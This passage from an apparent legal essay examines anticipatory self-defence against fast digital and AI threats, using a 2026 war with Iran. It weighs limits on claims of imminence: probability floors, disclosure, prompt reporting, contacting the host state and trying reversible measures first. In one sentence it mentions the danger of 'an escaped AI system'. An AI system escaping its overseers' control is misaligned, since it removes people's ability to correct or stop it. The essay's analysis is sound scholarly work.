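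If strict rules drive states to break the law, looser rules should lead them to follow it. That prediction failed in the 2026 war. The last window test was available and both attackers knew it well, but they attacked even though its leading author had said that it did not cover the attack. Loosening the rule enough to cover the attack would have meant dropping the requirement that the other side be committed to attacking, which would have left little for states to obey.

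Dannenbaum and Hamilton add that the attackers never tried the lawful routes they say had failed. The attackers did not ask the Council for authority, so no veto blocked them, and Dannenbaum and Hamilton doubt that they could have won the nine votes needed. They also did not go to the General Assembly under Uniting for Peace, a 1950 procedure that lets the Assembly recommend collective action when a veto blocks the Council. The 2004 High-level Panel observed that if the Council refuses to authorise preventive action, there is by definition time to try something else.

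This is a good answer for threats that take years to develop but a weak one for a state with an hour to act, because neither the Council nor the Assembly can meet, weigh evidence and vote that quickly. The reply that states will ignore unworkable law is therefore more persuasive for a sudden digital attack than for the nuclear programme that prompted the reply.

### Digital threats and two closing windows

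The tests require a committed attacker and no milder remedy, and these conditions are hard to meet in most of the AI cases. A government does not meet them just by describing a threat as its last chance to act. The concern is that it can describe almost any fast digital threat this way, and nobody else will be able to dispute the claim.

One reason is that digital operations are often covert. The United States and Israel sent letters about Iran, which other governments and lawyers could examine and criticise. A state that secretly wrecks a foreign data centre sends no letter, so there is no claim to reject and the law stays as uncertain as before. States also disagree about which digital operations count as force. One government may think it is only disrupting a rival's computers while the rival believes that an armed attack has begun, so each will see the other as having struck first.

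The danger is greatest when both sides think they are about to lose the chance to strike. Suppose States A and B each have secret access to the other's military networks, and each learns that its access will end tomorrow, when the other repairs the flaw that allows it. State A rates the harm from being hit first at 100, from striking first at 40, and from neither state attacking at zero. It does better to strike if the chance that State B will attack tonight is above 40 per cent.

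- State A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that State B will attack out of ambition. On that figure alone, it waits.
- It then adds a 20 per cent chance that State B has no such ambition but will attack because it fears State A.
- The total is 50 per cent, so State A now does better to strike, although State B is no more aggressive than before.

State B can make the same calculation. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling, thinking of nuclear bombers, called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

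The choice of legal test can ease or worsen this problem. The restrictive view cannot justify a first strike by both states, because only one can strike first. A test based on reasonable expectations might justify both strikes, since each government may have good evidence that the other is preparing to attack. A supporter of the last window test would reply that a state preparing only in case it is attacked is not committed to attacking. That is true, and neither state would strike if both could see it, but from outside such preparation looks much the same as preparation for an attack.

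Rubio's explanation of the 2026 war shows how an alliance can produce the same result. On his account, Israel's plan to attack made Iran's retaliation imminent, which entitled the United States to attack Iran. If this were the law, any two allies could create an imminent threat whenever one of them decided to go to war.

Machines would leave less time to notice such mistakes, and the risk of false alarms adds up across countries. Suppose ten states each let an automated system begin a response, and each system has a 1 per cent chance per year of hitting an innocent country. Over ten years the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though each government might think its own 1 per cent risk acceptable. If the country that is hit also has an automated system, the state that acted on a false alarm would face a real attack within seconds, before officials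 in either country had read a report.

### Limits on the use of imminence

States could keep a wide test of imminence and limit how governments use it. The most common proposals for doing so would have quite different effects, and the war with Iran gives some idea of how large they would be.

A *floor on probability* would forbid anticipatory force unless an attack was, say, at least 90 per cent likely. This would put a number on the high confidence that the stricter reading of Bethlehem's principles demands. The floor must apply to the chance of an attack, not to the chance that an adversary will gain a capability. In its letter, Israel expressed great confidence about Iran's weapons programme but did not estimate how likely Iran was to use a bomb. A floor is weak because governments choose their own estimates. If five agencies put the same risk at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 per cent, a cabinet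 that wants to act can rely on the 90 per cent estimate. A floor would work better if a state also had to report how much its own analysts disagreed.

Disclosing the evidence would address secrecy directly. Governments resist it because it can expose a spy or a hacked network, and disclosure before a strike may warn the target. Disclosure also does not guarantee that the evidence is true. In February 2003 the United States showed the Security Council detailed intelligence on Iraq's weapons, much of it wrong, as Russia's delegate recalled in substance when the Council met about Iran. But the claims left a public record, which a state acting on secret evidence does not. Inspectors could test some of the claims, and later governments have found it harder to get their own accepted.

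*Prompt reporting* under Article 51 is the only one of these limits that already binds every UN member, but the practice is loose. The American report on the 2025 strikes is dated five days after them, the report on the 2026 war ten days after it began, and Rubinstein's full explanation came on the fifty-second day. By then the government had dropped its original claim of an imminent threat. A stricter practice would hold a state to the grounds in its first report unless it could show that it had learned something new. That would have made it harder for the government to change its justification, though it would not have prevented the attack on Iran. Reporting does not help against sabotage that a state never admits, although the ICJ said in 1986 that a failure to report may suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence.

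A *duty to contact the host state first* would have done little to protect Iran. The United States was already talking to it through Oman, and attacked while further talks were planned. The duty is also unrealistic when the host state is the attacker, because contacting it would reveal the planned strike. It is much more useful when the danger comes from a private company or an escaped AI system, since the host government may be able to stop it and has no reason to protect it. Contact would also expose some false alarms. States would need to agree in advance whom to call and how long to wait for an answer, so that the duty still applies when time is short.

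Requiring *reversible measures before destructive ones* suits digital threats best. A state would have to try suspending an account or cutting a connection before it burned out the chips or bombed the building, unless it could show that the milder step would fail. Necessity arguably requires this already, but a specific rule would be harder to argue away. It would also reduce the harm from errors that the other limits don't prevent. If State A wrongly pauses a harmless system in State B for a day, it can restore the system and apologise without stretching the law of self-defence to justify its mistake.

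A defender may object that a mild measure will reveal its only way into the enemy's network. That will sometimes be true, and the defender should then have to explain why. Mild measures are also tempting, which is the harder problem. A government that would never bomb a foreign data centre might pause one every few months, on weaker evidence each time, and the host state could mistake the next interruption for the start of an attack.
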